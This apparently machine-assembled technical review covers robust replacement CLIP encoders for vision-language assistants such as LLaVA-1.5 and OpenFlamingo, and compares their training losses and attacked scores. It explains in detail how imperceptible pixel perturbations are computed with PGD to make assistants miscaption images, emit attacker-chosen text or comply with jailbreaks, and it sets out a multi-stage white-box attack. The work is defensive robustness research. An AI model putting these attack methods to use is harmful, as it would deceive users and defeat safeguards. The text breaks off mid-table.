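# Robust CLIP image encoders in vision-language assistants: resistance to attack and cost

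## How vision-language assistants use CLIP and how altered images mislead them

A vision-language assistant is an AI system that takes an image and text, such as a question about the image, and answers in text. It usually has three parts: an encoder, which turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers); a language model, which writes the answer; and a smaller part that connects the two. In many assistants the encoder is the image half of CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI released in 2021. An attacker who changes an image's pixels too slightly for people to notice can make such an assistant describe things that are not there or output a sentence the attacker chose. One proposed defence replaces only the encoder of a finished assistant with a version of CLIP trained to resist such changes. This swap takes little computing because the language model does not need retraining. It is less clear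 how much the swap protects the assistant and how much it reduces accuracy on ordinary pictures.

### CLIP

CLIP stands for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. It consists of an image network and a text network, which both turn their input into a vector of the same length. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two networks together on 400 million images from the internet, each paired with text. They had first tried training a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned to recognise objects slowly, so they switched to the easier task of picking out which text belongs to which image.

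Each training step takes a batch of N = 32,768 image-text pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image vector with every text vector. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. The step then adjusts both networks to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N mismatched ones. After training, a photograph of a dog on a beach has a higher cosine similarity with "a dog on a beach" than with a sentence about a kitchen.

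That is enough to classify images without any further training. One writes a sentence for each class, "A photo of a cat", "A photo of a dog" and so on, and picks the class whose sentence best matches the image:

$$\text{class}(x) = \arg\max_k \, \cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_k))$$

Here φ is the image network, ψ the text network, x the image and t_k the sentence for class k. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the best CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy this way without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training examples. Putting the class name into "A photo of a …" raised accuracy by 1.3 points over using the bare name, which can be ambiguous (ImageNet has both crane birds and construction cranes). Radford and colleagues also found that CLIP was weak at some tasks people find easy, such as counting objects and judging the distance to the nearest car.

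### From the image to the answer

An assistant needs only CLIP's image network, but it takes more from that network than the single vector used for classification. The relevant version, ViT-L/14, divides the image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and computes a vector for each. These patch vectors keep some information about what is where in the image.

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which takes images of 336 by 336 pixels. CLIP divides each image into a grid of 24 by 24 squares, giving 576 patch vectors, according to *Imp* (2024), a paper on small assistants for phones. LLaVA-1.5 reads these vectors from CLIP's second-to-last layer, where each has 1,024 numbers. A two-layer connecting network converts each vector to 4,096 numbers, the size the language model uses for words. *OnceSelect* (2026), a study of how to choose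 training data, gives these dimensions for the 7-billion-parameter version. The 576 converted vectors then join the word vectors of the user's question in one sequence. Vicuna, a chat model derived from Meta's Llama, takes this sequence as input and produces the answer piece by piece.

LLaVA-1.5 follows the two-stage training of the original LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) had described a few months earlier in *Visual Instruction Tuning* and which used a simpler connector, a single matrix. In the first stage, they trained only the connector, on captioned images, so that its outputs would fit the word vectors of an unchanged language model. In the second, they trained the connector and the language model together on questions and answers about images. The encoder's weights stayed frozen in both stages. LLaVA-1.5 used 558,000 examples in the first stage and 665,000 in the second,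 and training took about a day on eight graphics processors.

OpenFlamingo, an open copy of DeepMind's Flamingo model (Gao, Awadalla and colleagues, 2023), feeds the image in differently. In the 9-billion-parameter version, a trainable module called a resampler condenses the patch vectors from a frozen CLIP ViT-L/14. The condensed vectors enter the language model, MPT-7B, through new cross-attention modules at every fourth layer rather than joining the text sequence. MPT-7B is also frozen. In cross-attention, each text position produces a query vector, which the module compares with a key vector computed from each image vector. The better the match, the more of that image vector's content the module adds to the text position. OpenFlamingo can also take several images in one prompt, so a user can show it a few worked examples before the picture in question.

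In both designs, the modules that link the image encoder to the language model, whether a connector or a resampler with cross-attention, were trained on the outputs of one fixed encoder. If a replacement encoder produces nearly the same outputs on ordinary images, the rest of the assistant should keep working without retraining. If its outputs differ much, these modules receive vectors unlike those in their training data, and the answers will suffer. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) tests the swap on LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo because each pairs a CLIP ViT-L/14 encoder with a different language model.

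Both are research models from 2023, and much stronger assistants have appeared since. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) still name CLIP as the typical encoder in open assistants and run their experiments on LLaVA-1.5. *Let ViT Speak* (2026) presents an alternative encoder with a different kind of pre-training, and compares it with others by freezing each inside a LLaVA-type model with a newer language model.

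### Adversarial images

An adversarial image is an ordinary image plus a small change, δ, that an attacker has computed to make a model make a mistake. No pixel value may change by more than the perturbation budget, ε, measured on a scale where 1 is the full range from dark to bright. With ε = 4/255, a value of 120 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may end up anywhere between 116 and 124. The attacker may shift all 338,688 values in a 336 by 336 pixel colour image at once, each in whichever direction does most harm. Schlarmann and colleagues judge changes at 2/255 to be completely imperceptible, but say a user who pays close attention could notice something at 4/255.

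To find a harmful δ the attacker needs a number that measures how wrong the answer is. Assistants produce text one word (strictly, one token, which may be part of a word) at a time, and give each candidate a probability. The loss for an answer y with m words is

$$L(\delta) = -\sum_{l=1}^{m} \log p(y_l \mid y_{<l},\, z,\, x+\delta)$$

where x is the image, z the text of the prompt and y_{<l} the words of the answer before the l-th. Take a three-word caption whose words get probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.8. The model then has a 16% chance of producing exactly that caption, and the loss is about 1.8. If an altered image pushes the loss up to 9, the chance falls to roughly one in 8,000.

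Schlarmann and Hein (2023), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, used this loss in two ways. In an untargeted attack, y is a correct answer and the attacker maximises the loss; any other output will do. After one photograph of grazing horses was altered by at most 1/255, OpenFlamingo captioned it as a giraffe trying to drink from a bucket. In a targeted attack, y is a sentence the attacker wants to see, such as "Please reset your password", and the attacker minimises the loss. Targeted attacks are harder because they must produce one exact string, and they took many more steps of computation.

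The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the loss. The attacker then moves every value a little in the direction that increases the loss, cuts back any change that exceeds ε, and repeats. This method is called projected gradient descent (PGD). A refinement called APGD adjusts the step size automatically, so the attacker only has to choose the number of steps. That number matters when judging a claim of robustness, because a model may withstand a short attack but fail against a longer one.

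Attacks also differ in who carries them out and against whom. Schlarmann and Hein consider a malicious third party who puts altered pictures on the web, where honest users find them and ask an assistant what they show. The budgets are small because the change has to be invisible; a suspicious user would not trust the answer. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and uses an image to make the assistant comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. Nobody has to be deceived about the image, so work on jailbreaks allows budgets of 16/255 and more, or sets no limit. A defence may do well in one setting and poorly in the other.

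Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attack requires the weights of the complete model, so that the attacker can compute gradients through all of it. Anybody can do this for openly published assistants such as LLaVA and OpenFlamingo. In a white-box attack on an assistant with a swapped encoder, the gradients run through the new encoder too, so the attacker targets the defended system itself. In a transferred attack, the attacker lacks this access, computes the altered image on another model, and hopes that it also works on the target. This is plausible when two assistants contain the same public encoder, because an image that disturbs the vectors in one disturbs the same vectors in the other. Transferred attacks are usually a weaker test of a defence, because the attacker optimised the image against a different model.

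### Training against attacks

The standard defence is adversarial training, in which a network trains on attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put it as a minimisation over a maximisation:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \right]$$

The inner part is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change to image x that maximizes the loss for the current weights θ. The outer part is the defender's problem of choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average over the training data. In practice, the program alternates between the two: for each batch of images, it runs some steps of PGD, then updates the weights on the altered images as if they were ordinary training examples.

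If the inner maximum were exact, a small loss would guarantee that no change within the budget does much damage, but PGD only approximates that maximum. Mądry and colleagues argued that the approximation is good enough because when they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD will resist any attack that relies on gradients, but granted that PGD might miss isolated points with much higher loss. Robustness figures for networks trained this way therefore come from attacks that people have run, and a better attack can lower them.

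L in the formula can be the loss on the assistant's whole answer, in which case every PGD step has to pass through a language model with billions of parameters. It can also be a loss on the encoder's output alone, which takes far less compute. TeCoA and FARE, the two main methods for making replacement encoders, both compute the loss on the encoder's output but use different loss functions.

### Measures

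Researchers mostly test these assistants by having them caption photographs from the COCO and Flickr30k collections or answer questions about images. They usually score captions with CIDEr, which Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh (2014) designed to measure how closely a caption matches what most people would write. CIDEr reduces words to their stems and counts the sequences of one to four words that the caption shares with several human captions of the same image. It gives rare sequences more weight than those that are common across the whole collection, such as "in a". The score is an average of cosine similarities between these weighted counts.

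By that definition, CIDEr could not exceed 1, but published scores use a larger scale. They often come from a variant called CIDEr-D. *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) describes this variant, which penalizes differences in length and limits the credit for repeated words to make the measure harder to game. CIDEr is not a percentage, and Schlarmann and Hein cite 155.1 as the best score of any model on COCO at the time. They also shuffled human captions among the images and found that these scored about 3 on average, so a score near 3 means that the captions have essentially nothing to do with the pictures. In tests by Gao and colleagues, OpenFlamingo-9B scored 79.5 on unaltered COCO images without worked examples in its prompt.

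Researchers score answers to questions by VQA (visual question answering) accuracy, which checks whether the assistant's answer exactly matches one of a set of answers that people gave. A correct answer written as a full sentence could fail this check, so Liu and colleagues add an instruction to LLaVA-1.5's prompt that asks for a single word or phrase. Studies in this area often use two sets of questions, VQAv2, which is general, and TextVQA, where the images contain a lot of written text.

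Neither measure suits a targeted attack. There one simply counts how often the attacker's exact sentence appears in the output.

The last measure concerns hallucination, the mention of objects that are not in the image, and applies to unaltered pictures. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) found that the results of an older method, which counted invented objects in captions, depended heavily on how the request was worded. The share of LLaVA's captions with an invented object rose from 32.7% to 62.7% when the request was for "a brief description" instead of "a short caption". The paper's own test, POPE, asks yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and the right answer is yes for half of them. The other half ask about absent objects, which are chosen at random, from the most frequent objects in the collection,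 or from the objects that most often appear with those in the picture, depending on the version of the test. Li and colleagues call the last version, which is the hardest, "adversarial", though it does not alter the images.

POPE results usually appear as F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). An assistant that always answers yes has a precision of one half and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of about 67 out of 100. One model that Li and colleagues tested, MultiModal-GPT, had an F1 of 66.68 with an accuracy of 50.03%, no better than random guessing. LLaVA-1.5 with 7 billion parameters scored between 84.2 and 87.3 on the three versions of POPE in tests by Liu and colleagues, so useful assistants differ over a narrower range than the 100-point scale suggests. Scores from different papers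 may also not be comparable. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) points out that evaluators can extract the yes or no in several ways, for instance by searching the generated text for either word, and argues that the choice affects the result.

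## How the replacement encoders are trained, and why they can be swapped in

A replacement encoder's outputs must stay close to the original CLIP's on ordinary images and must not move far when the images are attacked. All the methods below start from CLIP's published weights and continue training on attacked images, which is called adversarial fine-tuning. They differ mainly in the loss, and some of the losses do not require outputs on ordinary images to stay close to the original CLIP's.

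### TeCoA: training with class labels

Mao and colleagues introduced TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training) in 2023. It applies adversarial training to CLIP's use as an ImageNet classifier. If f_k(x) is the cosine similarity between an image x and the sentence for class k, the loss for an image of class y is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}(y, x) = -\log \frac{e^{f_y(x)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)}}$$

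The fraction is the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. Training changes the image network but not the text network.

Mao and colleagues trained a smaller version of CLIP than the one in LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, with a budget of only 1/255, so Schlarmann and colleagues trained their own TeCoA encoders for ViT-L/14 with the same settings they used for FARE. To check that these settings did not disadvantage TeCoA, they also retrained the smaller network at 1/255. Their version classified 70.3% of clean ImageNet images correctly, against 54.6% for the published one. The differences between TeCoA and FARE reported below are therefore unlikely to come from poor training of TeCoA.

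One of Schlarmann and colleagues' two objections to the TeCoA loss is that it contains only the texts of ImageNet's classes. Training can therefore move the image vectors in any way that keeps those classes apart, even if this ruins their similarity to every other text. After training with TeCoA at 2/255, CLIP's accuracy rose on ImageNet but fell by an average of 13 points on 13 other datasets. QT-AFT (2025) still trains with text but replaces the class names with full captions, so that the attacks during training target more of what each picture shows.

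The other objection is that cosine similarity ignores a vector's length. Suppose the encoder's output for an image is (3, 4), which has length 5, and the vector of a class sentence is (1, 0). Their cosine similarity is 3/5 = 0.6. If training triples the image vector to (9, 12), its length becomes 15 and the cosine similarity is 9/15, still 0.6. The TeCoA loss is therefore also unchanged, so nothing in training prevents the vector from growing.

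An assistant's connector, however, does not divide by the length. If one of its outputs is 0.2 times the first number plus 0.1 times the second, that output is 1.0 for the original vector and 3.0 for the tripled one. The language model then receives a value three times as large as it would have received in training. A single correction would work if every vector had tripled, but training the replacement encoder may lengthen one image's vector and shorten another's. Schlarmann and colleagues note that retraining the connector would solve the length problem, but they see no easy solution for the problem of the missing texts.

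### FARE: keeping the original outputs

FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings) uses neither labels nor the text network. Its loss for an image x is

$$L_{\text{FARE}}(x) = \max_{|\delta_i| \le \varepsilon} \; \left\| \phi_0(x) - \phi(x+\delta) \right\|^2$$

Here φ₀ is the original encoder, which stays frozen, φ is the copy in training, and δ is a change to the image in which no pixel value δ_i exceeds the budget. The loss is the largest squared distance an attacker can create between the new encoder's output for the altered image and the original encoder's output for the clean one. Tripling an output from (3, 4) to (9, 12) does not increase the TeCoA loss, but it adds 6² + 8² = 100 to this one.

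This one expression covers both conditions because the unaltered image is also within the budget. The maximum is at least as large as the squared distance at δ = 0, so a small loss means that the two encoders produce similar vectors for the clean image too. If the loss were zero for every image, the new encoder would map each image, attacked or not, to the vector that the original encoder gives for the clean version.

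A training step works as follows.

1. The program takes a batch of 128 images from ImageNet and computes the original encoder's output for each clean image. These outputs are the targets.
2. It attacks each image with ten steps of PGD, moving pixel values by 1/255 at a time, to make the squared distance to the target as large as possible within the budget.
3. It runs the new encoder on the attacked images, averages the squared distances to the targets, and changes the new encoder's weights so as to reduce this average.

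At the start of training the two encoders are identical, so the distance for an unaltered image is zero. This is its lowest possible value, so the gradient is zero too. Because PGD uses the gradient to change the image, it has to begin from a slightly altered one.

Schlarmann and colleagues ran this for two passes over ImageNet, ignoring the labels, once with a budget of 2/255 (FARE²) and once with 4/255 (FARE⁴). They estimate that this took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP, which is consistent with a rough count of image evaluations. CLIP's training ran through 400 million images 32 times, or 12.8 billion evaluations. Two passes over ImageNet's 1.28 million images, with ten evaluations of each image for the attack and one for the update, make about 28 million, or 0.2% of CLIP's total.

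The researchers chose the training settings using a smaller network. Earlier work had found two or three attack steps enough for longer training on ImageNet, but they used ten in case their short fine-tuning needed stronger attacks to compensate. A learning rate ten times higher raised robustness on ImageNet by about five points but lowered clean accuracy on the other datasets from 48.6% to 44.4%, so they kept the lower rate. Replacing the squared distance with the sum of absolute differences changed no result by more than half a point.

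The method also does not require CLIP's own encoder. Some newer assistants have an encoder that was trained together with the language model. For these, Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying FARE to the finished assistant's encoder, which would then serve as φ₀.

### The bound on cosine similarity

A small distance between the old and new vectors also limits how much CLIP's classifications can change. Let u be the original encoder's vector for an image, v the new encoder's vector, and w the vector of any text. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that

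$$|\cos(v,w)-\cos(u,w)| \;\le\; \min\left(\frac{2}{\|u\|},\, \frac{2}{\|v\|}\right)\|v-u\|$$

The proof begins by scaling all three vectors to length 1. A cosine similarity is then an inner product with w/‖w‖, and the change in cosine similarity is the inner product of w/‖w‖ with the difference between the two scaled image vectors. An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), and w/‖w‖ has length 1. Hence

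$$|\cos(v,w)-\cos(u,w)| \;\le\; \left\|\frac{v}{\|v\|}-\frac{u}{\|u\|}\right\|$$

Next, add and subtract v/‖u‖ inside the norm:

$$\frac{v}{\|v\|}-\frac{u}{\|u\|} \;=\; \frac{v-u}{\|u\|} \;+\; \left(\frac{v}{\|v\|}-\frac{v}{\|u\|}\right)$$

The first term on the right has length ‖v − u‖/‖u‖. The term in brackets is v times a number, and its length is |‖u‖ − ‖v‖|/‖u‖. Since the lengths of two vectors cannot differ by more than the distance between the vectors, this is also at most ‖v − u‖/‖u‖. Their sum therefore has length at most 2‖v − u‖/‖u‖. Exchanging u and v gives a limit of 2‖v − u‖/‖v‖, and the smaller of the two limits applies.

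For example, suppose both image vectors have length 20 or more and are a distance of 1 apart. Then no cosine similarity can have changed by more than 2/20 × 1 = 0.1. If the image originally scored 0.30 with "A photo of a dog" and 0.05 with "A photo of a cat", the new scores are at least 0.20 for the dog and at most 0.15 for the cat, so the classification stays the same. At a distance of 3, the limit is 0.3. The dog score could then fall to 0 and the cat score rise to 0.35, so the bound no longer rules out a change of class.

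The inequality still holds if v is the new encoder's vector for an attacked image, because the proof does not require both encoders to see the same pixels. The bound therefore applies under attack too, with the distance that appears in the FARE loss. But PGD may miss the worst alteration, in which case it underestimates the largest distance and the calculated bound is too low.

The theorem gives a real but loose guarantee for classification with CLIP, and a much weaker one for assistants, which do not compute cosine similarities with text vectors. It also covers only the single vector that summarises the image, while LLaVA uses the patch vectors from the second-to-last layer and OpenFlamingo also uses the outputs for all patches. Schlarmann and colleagues compute the training loss on the summary vector alone too, and report that including all the vectors took more memory and compute without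 improving results.

A plausible reason this works is that CLIP's last layer computes the summary vector partly from the previous layer's patch vectors. An attack that badly disturbs those patch vectors will often disturb the summary too, and training then counteracts it. But the last layer filters out some changes to the patch vectors. These changes don't affect the loss, but LLaVA's connector may still respond to them because it reads the vectors before that layer. The case for swapping FARE into an assistant therefore rests more on tests of the whole assistant than on the theorem.

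### How far the outputs move

Schlarmann and colleagues also measured how far each encoder's summary vectors are from the original CLIP's. They took 500 images from ImageNet's validation set, which the encoders had not seen in training, and attacked them with 100 steps of APGD at 4/255. The table gives the average squared distance from the original CLIP's vector for the clean image.

| Encoder | Clean image | Attacked image |
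|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA² | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| FARE² | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE⁴ | 47.6 | 81.9 |

These distances are squared, which exaggerates the ratios between them. After taking square roots, the output for a typical clean image is about 17 units from the original CLIP's with TeCoA⁴ and about 7 with FARE⁴. An attack moves the original CLIP's output by about 30 units. Under attack, FARE⁴'s output is about 9 units from the original CLIP's output for the clean image.

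Most of TeCoA's displacement from the original CLIP is present before any attack. For TeCoA⁴, the figure rises only from 292.7 on clean images to 335.0 under attack. The encoder may therefore be quite stable, but with outputs in a different place from CLIP's. That is a serious problem for a connector trained on CLIP's outputs, but need not be one for a connector trained on TeCoA's. The measurements don't establish how stable TeCoA is, because they compare its vector for each attacked image with the original CLIP's vector, not with TeCoA's own vector for the clean image.

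FARE⁴ is trained against stronger attacks than FARE². Its outputs for attacked images are closer to the original (81.9 against 103.9 for FARE²), but its outputs for clean images are further away (47.6 against 32.7). The usual trade-off between robustness and clean performance is already visible in the vectors.

Even the smaller distances are too large for the theorem to give a tight bound. At a distance of about 7, which is typical for FARE⁴ on clean images, it guarantees a change in cosine similarity below 0.1 only if the vectors are at least about 140 units long. The actual changes may be far smaller than the bound.

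FARE is trained to minimize the quantity in the right-hand column, so it does best in this comparison, as expected. The test images also come from the same collection as the training images, and the drift could be larger on other kinds of pictures. Still, the figures show that FARE's training works as intended on new ImageNet photographs, and that TeCoA leaves the summary vectors far from their original positions.

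### Sim-CLIP: matching a clean image and its attacked copy

Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, replace the squared distance with cosine similarity and drop the comparison with the original CLIP. The encoder in training processes both the clean image and its attacked copy, giving the vectors R_c and R_p, and the loss rewards agreement between them:

$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\cos(R_p, \text{sg}(R_c)) + \cos(R_c, \text{sg}(R_p))\big]$$

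The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, meaning that the program treats the vector inside it as a constant when calculating weight updates. The rest of the recipe is close to FARE's: ImageNet images, ten steps of PGD, two passes and the same learning rate, with batches of 64. It is less clear what the attack maximises during training. Hossain and Imteaj write that they discard the labels, but their formula for the attack uses a cross-entropy loss with the image's true label.

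Hossain and Imteaj give two reasons for abandoning FARE's squared distance, but neither is convincing. First, they argue that distances between points become nearly uniform in spaces with many dimensions, so an attacked image may lie about as far from its clean version as from an unrelated image. But they also note that maximising cosine similarity is equivalent to minimising the squared distance between vectors scaled to length 1, so a general problem with distances in many dimensions would affect their loss as well. Second, they argue that squared distance favours similarity between pixels over similarity in meaning, but FARE measures distance between the encoder's outputs, not between pixels.

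The change leaves the length of the vectors unconstrained. If the clean image gives (3, 4) and the attacked copy (9, 12), the Sim-CLIP loss is −1, the lowest possible value. The objection to TeCoA's use of cosine similarity applies here too. The loss also stays the same if training rotates every output by the same angle, although a connector trained on the old outputs would then work poorly on the new ones. Sim-CLIP stays near the original CLIP only because training starts there, uses a low learning rate and is short. Hossain and Imteaj swap it into LLaVA and OpenFlamingo without retraining anything else, and report good scores on clean images. Such scores are the only evidence that the swap works, since there is no argument for Sim-CLIP like the one for FARE.

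A loss that depends only on agreement can also lead to collapse, where the encoder gives the same vector for every image, which reaches the minimum of −1 but makes the encoder useless. Hossain and Imteaj rely on the stop-gradient to prevent this, but in the formula as printed it cannot do so. The first term of the loss passes gradient only through R_p and the second only through R_c, so together they give half the gradient of the plain cosine similarity. The direction is unchanged, and the optimiser, AdamW, largely cancels the difference in size, so training is nearly the same as without the stop-gradient. SimSiam, an earlier method with a similar loss, breaks this equivalence by putting an extra small network on one side of each comparison, but the Sim-CLIP formula contains no such network.

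### SLADE: adding a loss on patches

The same two researchers, Hossain and Imteaj (2025), tested the stop-gradient in the supplement to *SLADE*, a later method. Without it, the loss dropped to −1 early in training, which is the sign of collapse. If the formula for Sim-CLIP were complete, removing the stop-gradient should have made little difference. Their code may include a component that the formula omits, or SLADE's loss may differ from Sim-CLIP's in this respect.

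SLADE adds an alignment loss on patches to the one on the whole image. A weight λ sets the balance, from only the whole-image loss at λ = 0 to only the patch loss at λ = 1. To choose λ, Hossain and Imteaj trained encoders for one pass at 4/255, put them into LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, and had both assistants caption 500 attacked COCO images. Both produced their best captions at λ = 0.6. They write that the encoder loses the overall meaning of the image when trained with the patch loss alone, and fine detail when trained with the whole-image loss alone.

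SLADE's patch loss looks like a remedy for the gap in FARE, whose loss leaves out the patch vectors. It also seems to conflict with Schlarmann and colleagues' finding that a loss on all the vectors brought no gain, but the two may not be comparable. SLADE's patches measure 16 by 16 or 32 by 32 pixels, while ViT-L/14 divides an image into squares of 14 by 14, so SLADE's patch loss does not simply apply to the vectors that LLaVA reads. SLADE's two patch sizes differed by less than one CIDEr point, and Hossain and Imteaj chose the larger because it needs less compute.

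### OCRT: adding information about objects

In *OCRT*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) keep FARE's squared distance and give the encoder an additional input. They reason that people recognise a blurred or partly hidden scene from the relations between its objects, so an encoder with access to such relations should be harder to mislead.

A separate module produces this input. It starts with a fixed number of random vectors, one for each possible object, and repeatedly refines each vector using different parts of the encoder's output. It learns to do this without labels, by reconstructing the encoder's output from the object vectors. It then rates each object by its average cosine similarity to the others, drops the lowest-rated ones as irrelevant, and connects the rest in a graph where higher-rated objects get more links. Linked objects exchange information, and the module condenses the result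 into a few vectors called relation tokens. The new encoder processes these tokens alongside the image patches, and training pulls its output for the attacked image towards the original CLIP's output for the clean one.

The target is thus the same as in FARE, which gives the same reason to expect that the encoder can replace CLIP. But if the encoder needs the relation tokens when deployed, as it does in the loss, the module that computes them must be added to the assistant too. An attacker with full access could then also attack that module. The formula doesn't specify whether the tokens come from the clean image or the attacked one during training. This matters because a deployed assistant that receives an attacked image has no clean copy from which to compute them.

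### AdPO: training on the assistant's answers

All these losses are computed from the encoder's output. *AdPO* (Liu, Gui and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the text that an assistant produces, though it still changes only the encoder's weights. It adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training chat models on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model, called the reference.

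In AdPO the pairs come from the model itself. For each ImageNet image x, the program computes an attacked version x_adv by maximising the same distance as in FARE. It then asks the assistant what each image shows. The answer for the clean image, y_w, counts as preferred and the answer for the attacked image, y_l, as rejected. The first part of the loss is

$$L_P = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x_{\text{adv}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x_{\text{adv}})}\right)$$

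where π_θ is the probability that the assistant in training gives to an answer, π_ref the probability under the reference, σ the function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β = 0.1. (The prompt is the same throughout and does not appear here.) At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose that after some training the clean answer has become 1.2 times as probable as under the reference and the attacked answer a tenth as probable. The difference of the logarithms is then about 2.5, and the loss falls to 0.58.

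This part of the loss, L_P, makes the wrong answer less likely under attack without making the right one more likely. A second part, L_A, makes the right answer more likely. It is the ordinary loss for producing the clean answer y_w when the assistant sees the attacked image. The total loss is L_P + λL_A, with λ = 1. The paper is inconsistent about the effect of a larger λ, linking it to better robustness in the description of the method and to better clean performance in the report of the experiment. Better robustness is the expected effect, since L_A involves only attacked images.

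In *AdPO*, the later conference version, Liu, Gui and colleagues (2026) replace L_A with a variant meant to reduce overfitting. They also consider the possibility that the answer to an attacked image is correct. They write that the model does not change if the preferred and rejected answers cannot be told apart, but this does not follow from the formula. Its two terms involve different images, so even with identical answers, L_P pushes the probability of the answer up for the clean image and down for the attacked one. This would push an encoder that already withstands the attack in the wrong direction. The second part of the loss counteracts this, so it is more important than its role as an addition suggests.

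Training on answers requires a language model, which adds computation to each step. Liu and colleagues limit this by using TinyLLaVA, a small assistant with the same CLIP encoder and a language model of 450 million parameters, less than a tenth the size of LLaVA's. The attack only maximises a distance between encoder outputs, so it does not use the language model. They train for two passes over ImageNet with ten PGD steps, and describe this as about as efficient as earlier methods.

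Liu and colleagues then move the encoder from TinyLLaVA to LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo. AdPO's loss has no term that keeps the vectors close to their original values, but it does keep them usable for a connector and language model built for CLIP's outputs. It also covers all the encoder outputs that TinyLLaVA uses, not just the summary vector. However, each assistant has its own connector, so a change in the vectors that doesn't affect TinyLLaVA could still affect LLaVA-1.5, and more so OpenFlamingo, which takes in images differently. In the tests, the encoder worked well in both new assistants, with clean scores close to those of the original CLIP.

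## White-box attacks on captioning and question answering

Good scores on clean images show only that an assistant can still use the new encoder's vectors. A white-box attack on the whole assistant, including the new encoder, is a harder test. Schlarmann and colleagues ran such attacks on two assistants with swapped encoders, and several later papers reuse their method or compare new encoders with their published scores. Swapping the encoder makes the assistants much more robust in all of these tests, but estimates of the improvement differ by a factor of two or more, largely because some attacks are stronger than others.

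### Design of the test

Schlarmann and colleagues replaced only the encoder in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 and the 9-billion-parameter OpenFlamingo. They ran each assistant with the original CLIP and with the TeCoA and FARE encoders for both training budgets. The assistants captioned photographs from COCO and Flickr30k and answered questions from VQAv2 and TextVQA. OpenFlamingo received a text prompt without example pictures, and LLaVA received its usual system prompt with an instruction for the task. Clean scores cover all available images, but attacked scores cover only 500 random images per dataset because the attacks take so much computing.

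An attack that raises the loss for a single human caption can still leave the assistant's answer correct. If the caption is "A yellow train on the tracks", the attack may make that sentence very improbable, but the assistant may then answer "A train travelling through a town", which is also correct. The multi-stage attack of Schlarmann and colleagues therefore uses several reference answers in turn. Each COCO or Flickr30k image has five human captions, and the attack proceeds as follows.

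1. It runs 100 steps of APGD to raise the loss for the first caption. The calculations use half precision, which stores each number in 16 bits.
2. It scores the assistant's new caption. If the CIDEr score is below 10 on COCO or below 2 on Flickr30k, the image counts as broken and the attack leaves it alone from then on.
3. It repeats both steps with the other four captions on the images that remain.
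4. It attacks the surviving images once more in single precision, with 32 bits per number. This last run starts from the alteration that had done the most damage so far and uses the caption that produced it.

Single precision makes the attack stronger but slower, so removing the easy images first saves time. The thresholds are less than a tenth of LLaVA's normal scores. The attack stops once a caption scores below the threshold, so even the lowest scores reported below might fall a little further if the attack continued.

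For questions, the attack uses the five most frequent of the ten human answers and stops when the assistant's answer scores zero. It then adds targeted attacks in single precision that try to make the assistant answer "Maybe" and, except on TextVQA, "Word". These help because an assistant that can no longer recognize what is in the picture may still guess correctly, especially when the answer is yes or no, while "Maybe" and "Word" are almost never right.

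Tang and colleagues later adopted the same attack and sample size for testing OCRT.

### Scores under attack

Each cell in the table gives the clean score, then the scores at 2/255 and 4/255. COCO and Flickr30k scores are CIDEr, and TextVQA and VQAv2 scores are percentages.

| Assistant and dataset | CLIP | TeCoA² | FARE² | TeCoA⁴ | FARE⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, COCO | 115.5 / 4.0 / 3.1 | 98.4 / 44.2 / 30.3 | 109.9 / 53.6 / 31.0 | 88.3 / 50.9 / 35.3 | 102.4 / 57.1 / 40.9 |
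| LLaVA, Flickr30k | 77.5 / 1.6 / 1.0 | 57.1 / 23.2 / 15.3 | 71.1 / 29.5 / 17.5 | 48.6 / 27.9 / 19.5 | 61.6 / 31.4 / 22.8 |
| LLaVA, TextVQA | 37.1 / 0.5 / 0.0 | 24.1 / 12.1 / 8.8 | 31.9 / 14.7 / 9.1 | 20.7 / 12.6 / 9.3 | 27.6 / 15.8 / 10.9 |
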